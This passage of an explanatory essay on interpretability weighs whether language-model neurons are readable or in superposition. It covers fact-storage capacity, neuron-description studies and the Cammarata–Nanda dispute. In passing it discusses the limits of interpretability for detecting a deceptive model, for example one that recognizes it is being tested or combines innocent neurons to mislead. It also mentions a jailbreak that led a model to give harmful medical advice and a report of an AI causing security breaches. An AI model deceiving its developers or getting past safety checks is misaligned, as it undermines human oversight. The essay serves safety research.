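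A stable code makes circuits much easier to trace, because researchers can compare the output vector of one neuron directly with the gate and up vectors of a later one. But it is little evidence about whether the residual stream contains superposition, because the directions for "John" and thousands of other concepts could stay the same from layer to layer and still overlap. The two findings fit the division Linsefors expects between the residual stream and the MLP neurons.

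### What the tests mean for Cammarata and Nanda

Nanda judged the work before any of these results appeared. They do not contradict his statement that superposition is real, since none of them rules out superposition in the residual stream, and several are compatible with some superposition among neurons. A stronger claim, that unrelated features routinely share MLP neurons, is now harder to defend. The findings on modes and on output vectors both count against it, and they come from different teams using different methods.

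The simulation test is Cammarata's best answer to the objection that he stretches the word "readable". A neuron is readable in a fairly demanding sense, at least for strong activations, if its description can repair most of the restorable damage from removing it. The 95 percent result adds less, because random text is an easy comparison. The evidence is mixed on whether the work changes the outlook for interpretability. The growing number of neurons per token supports Nanda's caution, but the outputs keep a stable meaning across layers, which removes one of the obstacles to tracing large circuits and supports Cammarata's optimism.

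The step Cammarata cares about most remains largely untested. Tigges and colleagues treated the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question, and Shone and Dunlap looked for unrelated concepts in what neurons contribute. Neither study established whether contexts that share a neuron are more closely related than contexts taken from two different neurons. Having few modes per neuron would be welcome even if the modes were unrelated, but recursive generalization requires them to be related.

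The search for communities shows that small groups of neurons can sometimes account for a prediction, but it leaves open whether a group can represent something that the descriptions of its individual neurons don't suggest.

The choice of text could affect nearly all of these results. Four days after Goodfire's paper appeared, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and asked which prompts and documents it was based on. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate problems in new situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. testingthewaters suggested trying patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

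The same post proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. The Colorado neuron would fail this test on most text, because anyone can see that a passage mentions Boulder. It would pass if it fired on a passage that doesn't mention the state and correctly showed that the model had inferred where the events took place.

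## Whether storing many facts requires superposition

Language models store many arbitrary details, such as birthplaces, release dates and athletes' jersey numbers, and they seem to store far more of these than they have neurons. During the debate, an unnamed commenter argued that if so, each neuron must serve many unrelated details, which is superposition. None of Nanda's reported remarks about the essay mentions this argument, although he co-wrote two earlier studies that bear on it.

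The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether a neuron looks readable.

### Counting facts and neurons

Llama-3.1-8B, whose Instruct version contains the "John" neuron, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. Each neuron has a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector of that length, which makes 12,288 weights per neuron and about 5.6 billion across all the MLP blocks.

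Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and estimated about 3.6 bits per weight.

Converting bits into facts requires an assumption about how many bits each fact takes. Picking one answer from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. At 20 bits per fact, the MLP weights of Llama-3.1-8B have room for the following.

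| Bits per weight | Total capacity | Facts at 20 bits each | Facts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3 billion bits | 564 million | about 1,200 |
| 3.6 | 20.3 billion bits | 1.01 billion | about 2,200 |

These figures are upper limits, because the same weights also have to handle grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model can do. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training to reach 2 bits per weight, and many facts appear on the internet less often than that. But the conclusion holds even if the true number is much lower. At only 1 percent of the lower figure, the model would still store 5.6 million facts, or 12 for every neuron.

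### Facts and features

The argument has three premises.

1. The model stores more facts than it has MLP neurons.
2. Each stored fact is a separate feature in the activations of those neurons.
3. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features, and these will be unrelated because the facts are arbitrary.

The count makes it safe to assume that facts outnumber neurons. The weak step is assuming that each fact is a separate feature. A model stores facts in its weights and retrieves only a few at a time. When it processes text about Michael Jordan, its activations don't need to represent the capital of Mongolia. Superposition is a hypothesis about features in activations, so the number of facts in the weights does not directly determine how many features the neurons must represent.

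A single neuron can also store many facts without acquiring many meanings. The "John" neuron, for example, helps with both a password cracker and a Gospel author by making the same word more likely. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a simple on-off unit with N adjustable input weights can usually sort about 2N arbitrary patterns into any two chosen groups. In principle, a neuron with 4,096 inputs could memorize which of about 8,000 unrelated descriptions should lead to "John", while its output vector still meant only "John". A trained neuron would probably manage fewer, because its activation must also have roughly the right strength.

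Whether to call this superposition depends on what counts as a feature. John the Ripper might be a feature by Elhage and colleagues' definition, since a much larger network might well have a neuron just for it.

#### Combining readable neurons

Several readable neurons can also store a fact jointly. For example, a neuron for the name Michael might add 1 to the scores for basketball and swimming, because famous Michaels have competed in both. A neuron for Jordan might add 1 to basketball and, because of the golfer Jordan Spieth, 1 to golf. When the model reads "Michael Jordan", basketball would score 2, and swimming and golf would score 1 each. If a neuron for Phelps adds 1 to swimming, "Michael Phelps" would give swimming 2 and basketball 1. Each neuron can be described plainly, but none stores either athlete's sport by itself.

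This kind of adding cannot produce the right answers for every set of facts. Suppose four invented athletes include two tennis players, Ann Hill and Beth Ford, and two golfers, Ann Ford and Beth Hill. Let each first or last name contribute a positive or negative amount to tennis's lead over golf. The leads for Ann Hill and Beth Ford sum to the contributions of all four names, and so do the leads for Ann Ford and Beth Hill. That total would have to be positive for the tennis players and negative for the golfers, so no choice of contributions works.

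The model therefore needs at least one neuron that responds to a pair of names, such as one that fires only on "Ann" followed by "Hill". A thousand first names and a thousand surnames can form a million pairs, and if the facts about them follow no pattern, the model cannot give every pair a neuron. The memorization argument is strongest in this case, which is also awkward for Cammarata's view that a network with too few neurons uses coarser concepts. Although a coarse concept of a car is still useful, a model that merges Ann Hill with Ann Ford will get one of their sports wrong.

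*Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* examines a toy version of this problem, in which a network has to recognize valid pairs of first names and surnames. The paper presents a hand-designed network that solves the task by computing in superposition. It also reports that another network, trained on the task, partly used the same mechanism.

#### Storing facts in random neurons

Readable neurons are evidently not necessary for storing facts. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a gated MLP that stores facts without training. They treat a fact as a link from a key to a value, such as from a vector for "France" to a vector for "Paris". The MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value. Language models choose their next token in much the same way.

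They filled the input weights of their MLP with random numbers and calculated the output weights directly from the facts. They drew on the classic idea of a Hebbian memory, which links a key to a value by adding a term to the weights that combines the key's pattern of activity with the value. When the same key appears again, its term responds strongly because the patterns match, while the terms for other keys respond weakly and tend to cancel.

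Their design stores F facts in on the order of F log F weights, which is the best possible rate because each fact has to specify one of F answers. Ignoring the constant factor, a million facts would take about 20 million weights, or 1,600 neurons of the size found in Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron would respond to a random direction and contribute to hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, so nobody could write a sensible description of it.

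A gated MLP can hold facts at the best possible rate in neurons with no individual meaning. Garcia and his co-authors see building such a memory as a way to understand fact storage exactly, because the builder knows how it works. But their design doesn't show what training produces. According to Garcia and his co-authors, earlier studies found that trained language models also store facts near the best possible rate. A model could reach that rate with random neurons, readable ones, or a mix, so counting the facts it stores doesn't show which kind it has.

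#### Evidence from toy models

The link between memorization and superposition goes back to *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). The earlier toy models had unlimited training data, so memorizing individual examples would not have helped them. When Henighan and colleagues trained similar models on small datasets, the models memorized each training example by giving it its own direction, and these directions overlapped. However, as in the pentagon example, the overlap was in a hidden layer without an activation function, so the result applies more naturally to the residual stream than to neurons.

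There is less evidence that networks compute in superposition. In a toy model from 2025, 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 functions, with a lower loss than a network could achieve by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup. The model's noisy residual stream mixed its inputs, which was equivalent to mixing the training targets, and the neurons exploited the mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This shows that a network can seem to do more than its neurons allow for reasons unrelated to superposition, though it doesn't undermine the toy model that computed absolute values.

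### When a combination is superposition

A fact spread over many neurons is compatible with both Cammarata's view and its opposite. According to an Anthropic note on distributed representations, the two cases, composition and superposition, differ in how they generalize and in what later layers can compute from them with weighted sums.

A network with four neurons can illustrate the difference. Under composition, the neurons might stand for "in Europe", "in Asia", "city" and "river". Paris activates "in Europe" and "city", and the Mekong activates "in Asia" and "river". Each item uses one neuron for its place and one for its kind, so there are four combinations. Under superposition, the network could assign any pair of neurons to any item. Four neurons form six pairs, so it could store six items, such as Paris, chess, aspirin, the Mekong, jazz and the number 23.

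The superposed code holds more, but it is harder to use. With composition, one neuron represents being in Europe, and later neurons can read it even for a European city that the model has only just learned about. Superposition has no such neuron, and information about one item does not carry over to the next.

By this standard, a fact is stored by composition if each neuron's description is true of the fact and its contribution is useful there. Neurons for "Michael", "Jordan" and "athlete" would qualify. A fact is stored in superposition if the neurons' other uses are unrelated to it. A neuron for "Ann Hill" that also fired on Norwegian rivers would be a clear case, provided later layers told the two apart.

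Ablation, or switching off neurons, could help distinguish composition from superposition. Suppose a researcher switches off one neuron involved in remembering Michael Jordan's sport. Under composition, the damage should spread to related facts, such as those about other basketball players or other people called Jordan, whereas under superposition it should affect facts with nothing in common. The test works best on neurons chosen for their role in one fact, before anyone knows what else they do.

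### Nanda's earlier studies

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of neuron by training probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether the text has some property. They limited each probe to k neurons and varied k. If a probe does as well with one neuron as with many, one neuron is probably dedicated to the property. If it needs several, the model has spread the property across them.

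"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, small groups of neurons represented many properties in superposition. These neurons often helped detect two-word phrases such as "social security", and each one also responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed devoted to a single broad property, such as whether the text was in French. On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent each property, though this varied by property.

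The early layers provide some of the best evidence for superposition among the MLP neurons of real language models. A phrase like "social security" means something that its two words do not mean separately, and there are far more such phrases than neurons, much as with the million pairs of names. But this evidence does not meet the test that Cammarata applied to the car-dog circuit. A probe, which is not part of the model, can show that a group of neurons contains enough information to detect the phrase, but not whether anything later in the model uses that combination. The models studied are also older and smaller than the ones Cammarata audited.

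The middle layers fit Cammarata's view that neurons are readable well. Nanda had therefore co-written evidence for that view more than three years before he said Cammarata's work was not a significant update, which makes his judgment easier to understand.

In *Fact Finding*, from the end of 2023, Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, remembers which of three sports an athlete plays. Using about 1,500 names, they narrowed the lookup to five early MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. The model had little more than the pieces of a name before these layers, but a simple probe could read the sport from the residual stream after them.

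They could not explain how the neurons jointly carried out the lookup. They suspected that pure memorization might lack meaningful intermediate steps. Researchers can work out what each part of a general rule does by studying the many cases it applies to, but they can't do this with a table of unrelated facts. They suggested that researchers could perhaps treat the lookup as a black box and focus on what it retrieves. If they were right, Cammarata's approach may not work on some part of every language model, even if the rest is readable.

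### Facts spread over related neurons

Shone and Dunlap returned to the problem in November 2026. They named the apparent spread of facts over many neurons as one of three reasons researchers had given up on neurons. They confirmed the spread in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls facts through several paths that researchers can interpret. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are readable even though they are spread over many neurons.

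Composition predicts this, and it is stronger evidence against the memorization argument than any count could be. If facts were stored in arbitrary codes, the neurons behind a fact about basketball should often be about something unrelated.

How much this proves depends on how the neurons were judged to be related. Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons by what they add to the model's output. If changing a neuron stops the model from answering that Jordan played basketball, the neuron was probably making "basketball" more likely, which makes it related to the fact almost by definition. It is harder to explain why the neuron fired on Jordan. It might respond to a sensible property such as "famous athlete", or to an arbitrary list of memorized names. A Hebbian memory with random neurons would still fail the test based on outputs, because each neuron's output would be a mixture of unrelated answers.

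Related concepts also don't fully explain how a model recalls a fact. Michael Jordan wore number 23 for the Chicago Bulls, and Scottie Pippen wore 33 for the same team. Neurons for basketball, Chicago and the 1990s fire for both players, so they can't explain how the model matches each player to his number. The link between Jordan and 23 could come from a neuron that promotes "23" and fires for a memorized set of people, much like the "John" neuron, or from many small contributions by neurons with other functions. Facts like these, which differ only in their arbitrary details, would make the fairest test of the finding.

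### Linsefors's division

Linsefors rejects the memorization argument's conclusion for MLP neurons but accepts something close to it for the residual stream. She limits her claim to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression.

Her first reason is that superposition everywhere in a network would create too much interference. A rough calculation shows how quickly the problem can grow. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 features of strength 1 are present in the residual stream, a neuron that detects some other, absent feature picks up noise with a standard deviation of √100 ÷ 64, or about 0.16. If the neuron fires whenever its input exceeds 0.5, this noise will set it off about 7 times in 10,000. A layer of 14,336 such neurons would produce about 10 false alarms per token.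 If superposition among the neurons added the same amount of noise again, there would be about 170. Each false alarm would then write its own output into the residual stream, making it harder for the next layer to detect features correctly.

A network could correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. She also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. The neurons have no such bottleneck because each has its own activation.

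Her one piece of direct evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into separate parts. VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. One might expect more active parts than neurons if the blocks carried out more separate computations than they have neurons. The result is suggestive, but a single part could contain a whole table of facts, so a low count does not rule out neurons that serve unrelated facts.

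The interference argument is weaker for facts than for most computations. Garcia and his co-authors count a fact as stored as long as the correct answer scores higher than the alternatives, so the output can be quite noisy. Only a few facts matter at any token, which also keeps the noise down. Noise is much more harmful to an intermediate signal that later neurons need at the right strength. If MLP neurons use superposition anywhere, looking up rare and arbitrary facts is a likely place for it.

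Linsefors herself asks how models can store more facts than they have neurons without superposition, but she does not think the number of facts refutes her view. It could be right if neurons memorize lists of cases with the same answer, or if models store facts in combinations of readable neurons.

### Superposition between neurons

Superposition in the residual stream would make Cammarata's program harder to carry out, even if he is right about neurons. The strength of a direct connection between two neurons depends on how much the earlier neuron's output vector overlaps with the later neuron's gate and up vectors. When the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions, these overlaps are rarely zero, even between unrelated neurons.

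A neuron halfway through Llama-3.1-8B has about 229,000 neurons in the layers after it. If their directions were random unit vectors, about 300 of them would by chance overlap with its output vector by more than 0.05. Someone reading the weights would have to separate these accidental connections from the real ones.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that the problem would remain even if researchers found a perfect set of features, because those features would still pass through the narrow residual stream. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked never occurred together.

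To study interference weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the model's output and whether the effect helps or harms. If researchers could identify these weights reliably, they might be able to delete them and recover a sparser model with only the intended circuits. Tracing circuits on real text, as Goodfire does, avoids part of the problem because connections between neurons that are never active together don't show up. But the resulting explanation covers only the text that the researchers tried.

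If Nanda means only the residual stream, he and Cammarata can both be right, and these tangled connections would be a concrete reason for Nanda's caution about the wider outlook. The two still conflict if Nanda also means neurons, most plausibly over early layers that recognize phrases and names. Nanda's own 2023 work found superposition in those layers, and Cammarata's account of coarse but coherent concepts explains the least about arbitrary pairs.

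## What readable neurons are worth, and how researchers lined up

Nanda's second objection, that the outlook for interpretability has barely changed, could hold even if most neurons are readable. Whether it does depends on researchers' goals. Readable neurons give them most of what they need to name a network's parts, but help less with explaining a whole behaviour, such as how a model arrived at an answer, and still less with ruling out dangerous behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developers.

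### Nanda's record

Nanda once worked on the problem that Cammarata now considers mostly a misreading. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda assumed that a readable feature typically combines an extremely large number of neurons, which makes it hard to trace a computation through an MLP block. They explored replacing the block with a transcoder, a wider substitute that has only a few units active at a time, and tracing circuits through that instead. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders only approximate the original network.

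By 2025 Nanda's team had become more sceptical of such methods. In March they reported a practical test in which they trained simple classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used the model's raw activations did better than ones that used a sparse autoencoder's features, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. Their pragmatic vision, published that December, generalised this approach, advising researchers to pick a task with a measurable outcome, try the simplest method first, and move to a more elaborate one only if it does better.

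By that standard, someone would have to show that reading neurons helps, for instance by catching harmful prompts that a simple classifier misses. Goodfire's November tests measured how well its descriptions predict what neurons do, not whether reading neurons helps with such a task.

Nanda had applied the same standard to methods his own team had invested in, so he doesn't seem to have singled Cammarata out. But the standard can undervalue basic research whose uses come later. The microscope, for example, would have looked unimportant for most of its first two centuries if judged by how many patients it cured.

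### Naming the parts

Researchers could describe neurons in bulk two years before Cammarata's essay. In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, released descriptions of both poles of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. For each pole, the researchers collected the text excerpts that activated it most and had a language model write 25 candidate descriptions. They kept the candidate that best predicted the neuron's activations on other text.

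The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. A human expert who described 100 neurons for comparison took 3.6 minutes on each. At that pace, describing one pole of every neuron would take about 14 years of full-time work. Predictions based on the automated descriptions also had a slightly higher average correlation with the real activations (0.61) than predictions based on the expert's (0.55).

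Those scores are probably too high. In each test, 20 of the 25 excerpts were among those that activated the neuron most, and five were random. The model that made the predictions had also trained on similar descriptions. When Choi and colleagues used a general-purpose model instead, the correlations fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. They also found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions might not cover.

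They also found "bible" neurons that fired on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested superposition as a possible cause. Another possibility is that a neuron that detects chapter-and-verse references also fires on decimals such as 9.11 because the two look alike. Either way, the label would mislead someone who took it literally.

Goodfire's descriptions are more accurate than this, and its agents ran experiments on each neuron, while Transluce's explainer only read excerpts. That is progress, but researchers could already give the parts rough names. Choi and colleagues described the limitation as "Describing the what, not the how". A description shows when a neuron is active, but not how the model uses it to reach a decision.

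### Explaining a whole behaviour

Explaining a behaviour means finding the neurons responsible and working out how they interact. Transluce has published the closest evidence on how much readable neurons help with this. In the study that found neurons to be as sparse a basis as learned features, Arora and colleagues began with a simple grammatical task, in which a model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent".

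They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference and kept those that contributed most. They set all the other neurons to their average activations, then checked whether the preference remained. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, and a model with every neuron at its average has no preference. If the selected neurons alone give a preference of 3.8 points, they reproduce 95 percent of the behaviour. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the selected neurons to their averages, which should eliminate the preference. A set of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests.

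The study also suggests why researchers had underrated neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, whose individual entries, like those of the residual stream, have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. This independently supports Cammarata's complaint that researchers gave up on neurons partly because of poor tools.

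#### From 257 neurons to an explanation

Their more ambitious example was the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using Transluce's descriptions, the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin".

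They tested the groups by strengthening or weakening them. Adjusting five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that made sense. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron from the group for saying a capital was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. So readable neurons can reveal intermediate steps in a model's reasoning that don't appear in its output.

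But the researchers explained the behaviour with 23 neurons that they chose by hand, and the other 234 also contributed to the answer. The labels could also be a poor guide to a neuron's role. One neuron in the "Austin" group helps the model name the capital of Texas, but its description was about words ending in "un".

The number of connections is a bigger difficulty. For the grammatical task, which tests a rule that children learn, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and looked for the important connections among them. They needed roughly 100,000 connections to preserve a little over 80 percent of the behaviour. Spending one second on each would take about 28 hours. This problem would remain even if every neuron were perfectly readable. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

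#### Grouping neurons automatically

Three months later, several of the same researchers tried to automate the parts people had done by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes each neuron with two lists. One list records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each possible answer.

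Looking at the whole prompt matters because neurons often depend on distant text, which a description based only on the adjacent words can miss. Except in the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain why a neuron fired.

ADAG puts two neurons in the same group only if both lists are similar. It takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which stays low unless both are high. If two neurons respond to nearly the same words (a similarity of 0.9) but have different effects (0.1), the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. Using the harmonic mean prevents ADAG from grouping a neuron that promotes an answer with one that suppresses it. Language models then write and score a description of each group.

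On the questions about capitals, the automatic descriptions of what activated each group scored about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic descriptions of each group's effects scored better than human ones, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. The system also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the model by changing those groups. This is the sort of practical result Nanda's standard requires, although the researchers knew about the failure before they looked for its cause.

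The groups were not very distinct. A standard measure of clustering runs from −1 to 1, where values near 1 mean that members are much closer to their own group than to any other and values near 0 mean that the groups overlap. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups, so the boundaries partly reflect that choice. The groups are useful summaries, but they are weaker evidence about how the model is organized than the individual neurons are.

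#### Whether Transluce already knew this

Vincent Huang, who co-wrote Transluce's 2024 study, reportedly replied to Cammarata's essay that this was known a year earlier and was not enough to explain complex behaviours. His remark is close to Nanda's second objection, and Huang had tried to use neuron descriptions himself.

Huang is right that Transluce came first on the most practical claim, that people can work with neurons directly. Transluce had described a whole model's neurons by 2024 and traced circuits through them by January 2026. But it had left open whether superposition caused the neurons to misfire. Its studies also contain no equivalent of Cammarata's proposed explanation of why things share a neuron, his retrained image network, or his new readings of the old examples.

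The evidence so far also favours Huang on sufficiency. These studies explain short behaviours: choosing a verb, naming a capital, adding numbers or answering a medical question. An AI agent that works on a software project for a day produces a vast number of tokens, and a decision near the end may depend on something it read hours earlier. Nobody has published a neuron-level explanation of behaviour like that. Cammarata answers that AI agents could do the reading, and ADAG is an early sign that they can do some of it.

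In a 2024 note, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that a year earlier, superposition would have seemed the most important open problem, followed by scale, which is how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. If Cammarata is right, researchers no longer have to solve superposition for MLP neurons, but they still have to solve scale. How much this matters overall depends on which of the two problems was holding the field back.

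#### Training models with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. The remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts, and the connections between them were few and easy to interpret. According to an Alignment Forum post of the same title, some of the circuits are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

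However, these models are so expensive to train and run that the researchers doubt anyone will ever build a frontier model this way. They mainly hope to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

This work doesn't contradict Cammarata, because ordinary models could have readable neurons and still be hard to follow. But it suggests that researchers gain a lot by simplifying the connections as well. If Cammarata's approach can produce equally simple circuits from ordinary models, nobody will need the special ones. The 100,000 connections behind a grammatical rule suggest that it can't do so yet.

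### Ruling out dangerous behaviour

To rule out a behaviour, researchers have to show that a model lacks the machinery for it, which they cannot do with an incomplete list of its parts. Cammarata estimates that his team does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent of poles. Even that small a share could matter, because the experiment with state capitals showed that one neuron can change an answer.

A rough calculation suggests that readable neurons are much better suited to finding a dangerous mechanism than to proving that none exists. Suppose a dangerous behaviour involves 200 neurons, as the grammatical task did, and researchers cannot read 3 percent of neurons, scattered at random. They could read about 194 of the 200, which would give them plenty of clues that something was there. But there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one would be unreadable, so they could almost never account for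 the whole mechanism.

Both halves of the calculation assume that the unreadable neurons are otherwise like the readable ones. If they cluster in rare or unusual computations, dangerous behaviour might depend on them far more often than the 3 percent figure implies. The clues could also be hard to recognize. A model that deceives someone might use neurons for what that person believes, for leaving out details and for polite phrasing. Each has innocent uses, and a list of labels would not show that the model was combining them to mislead. A complete search would also have to cover the attention layers, which contain no MLP neurons.

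In May 2025, before the dispute, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI and that it was better to treat it as one safeguard among several. He did not expect it to give guarantees, so one obstacle getting smaller would give him little reason to change his mind.

For the more modest goal of monitoring, simple classifiers are the obvious alternative to readable neurons. They take little compute, and Nanda's team found that they work well. But someone has to decide what a classifier should detect and collect examples of it. By reading neuron descriptions, researchers could in principle notice something they had not thought to look for, such as a model recognizing that it is being tested. This could be the most valuable use of readable neurons, and it is a fair reply to Nanda. It has not yet been demonstrated, since even in the medical case the researchers started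 from a failure they already knew about.

### What the critics dispute

The critics quoted in the press object to different things, and some of their objections have aged better than others.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. "Hunch" was a reasonable description in October, when the essay was presented as a working hypothesis and its figures for language models came from preliminary audits. Goodfire's technical results have since strengthened the evidence for the claims about individual neurons. The word still fits the claim that things sharing a neuron are usually related, which nobody has tested properly in language models.

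The second part of Potts's criticism resembles Nanda's and has held up better. Potts is unlikely to be dismissing neurons out of unfamiliarity, since Arora and colleagues thanked him for comments on a draft of their paper on neuron circuits, in which they argue that researchers should exhaust the possibilities of neurons before turning to more complicated methods.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He said researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

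Hilton's figure may be so far below Cammarata's 90 percent because the two measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons with one main job. Another possible measure is how much of a neuron's detail a description captures. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, which take up about 197,000 bits at the usual 16 bits each. A ten-word description contains perhaps 100 bits, or about 0.05 percent of that. By this measure, researchers could label every neuron accurately and still understand well under 1 percent of the model. Hilton's quoted remark doesn't include a method, so this is only one way to arrive at such a low number.

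The measure is also too strict for many purposes. A doctor can understand what a heart does without knowing the position of every cell, and much of the detail in a model's weights is probably noise. A label may be enough to find the neurons behind a bad medical answer, but guaranteeing that a model will never deceive anyone might require understanding most of the remaining detail. Hilton's warning about the public applies mainly to readers who took "understand most neurons" to mean "understand most of the model".

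Other critics, such as Huang, doubted that the essay was new, and some doubted that it would do much for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Reading a model does not by itself change its behaviour, but it can show researchers where to intervene, as with the neurons behind the harmful medical advice, and whether a change in training removed a bad behaviour or only hid it. The doubt about alignment is therefore most convincing when it is about what researchers have achieved so far.

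### Why others welcomed the essay

Supporters made larger claims than critics did. Altman and a prominent OpenAI researcher praised the essay, and *Media Monitor* reported that another researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. These endorsements, like Nanda's dismissal, were short and contained little argument, so the case for or against the essay has to come mostly from research.

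Months before the essay appeared, Arora and colleagues had given several good reasons for working with neurons. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, so a circuit traced through one contains error terms that nobody can interpret. Its features can also have strange gaps. A feature for words beginning with S might fail to fire on "short" because a different feature fires on that word instead. Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model.

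Neurons are also available at every stage of training. Because the model keeps changing, researchers who rely on a sparse autoencoder may have to retrain it for each saved copy. With neurons, they can start reading immediately and follow the same ones from one copy to the next. This could help a company notice a bad tendency while it is developing, when it may be easier to correct. It also lets researchers test Cammarata's growth stories.

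Trends in model design may also help. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a model store more features while keeping activations sparse, and that mixture-of-experts designs enforce sparsity directly. If this is right, companies that redesign their models to save computing power may make them easier to read as a side effect. This reason is more speculative than the others, because larger models also use more neurons at each token.

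Finally, supporters could reasonably value the essay for changing what people try. The belief that neurons were hopeless had discouraged researchers from using them even as a baseline. Within weeks of the essay, inneratom-ai, Shone and Dunlap published further work on neurons. Cammarata said he hoped to encourage a safety community short on optimism. An essay can be very valuable in this way even if its main explanation turns out to be wrong. Nanda could agree with that, since his remark was about the state of the evidence.

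### Who stands to gain

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits when people believe that AI models are understandable. OpenAI was also a potential buyer at the time. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke repeatedly with Goodfire over the summer, as OpenAI staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks concerned a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was "particularly interested" in Cammarata's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale because it thought it could be more valuable without one.

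Altman's praise is therefore not impartial, but it doesn't show that he was promoting an investment, since an executive who found the research convincing would also want to buy the company. His interest shows that someone with a pressing problem thought the work might help, which is weak evidence that it will.

On 16 November OpenAI announced that Goodfire would embed interpretability researchers at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents Goodfire as one of four independent assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's main tasks are to monitor training runs, debug them and help with alignment, and its findings will go primarily to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said that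 the wider programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

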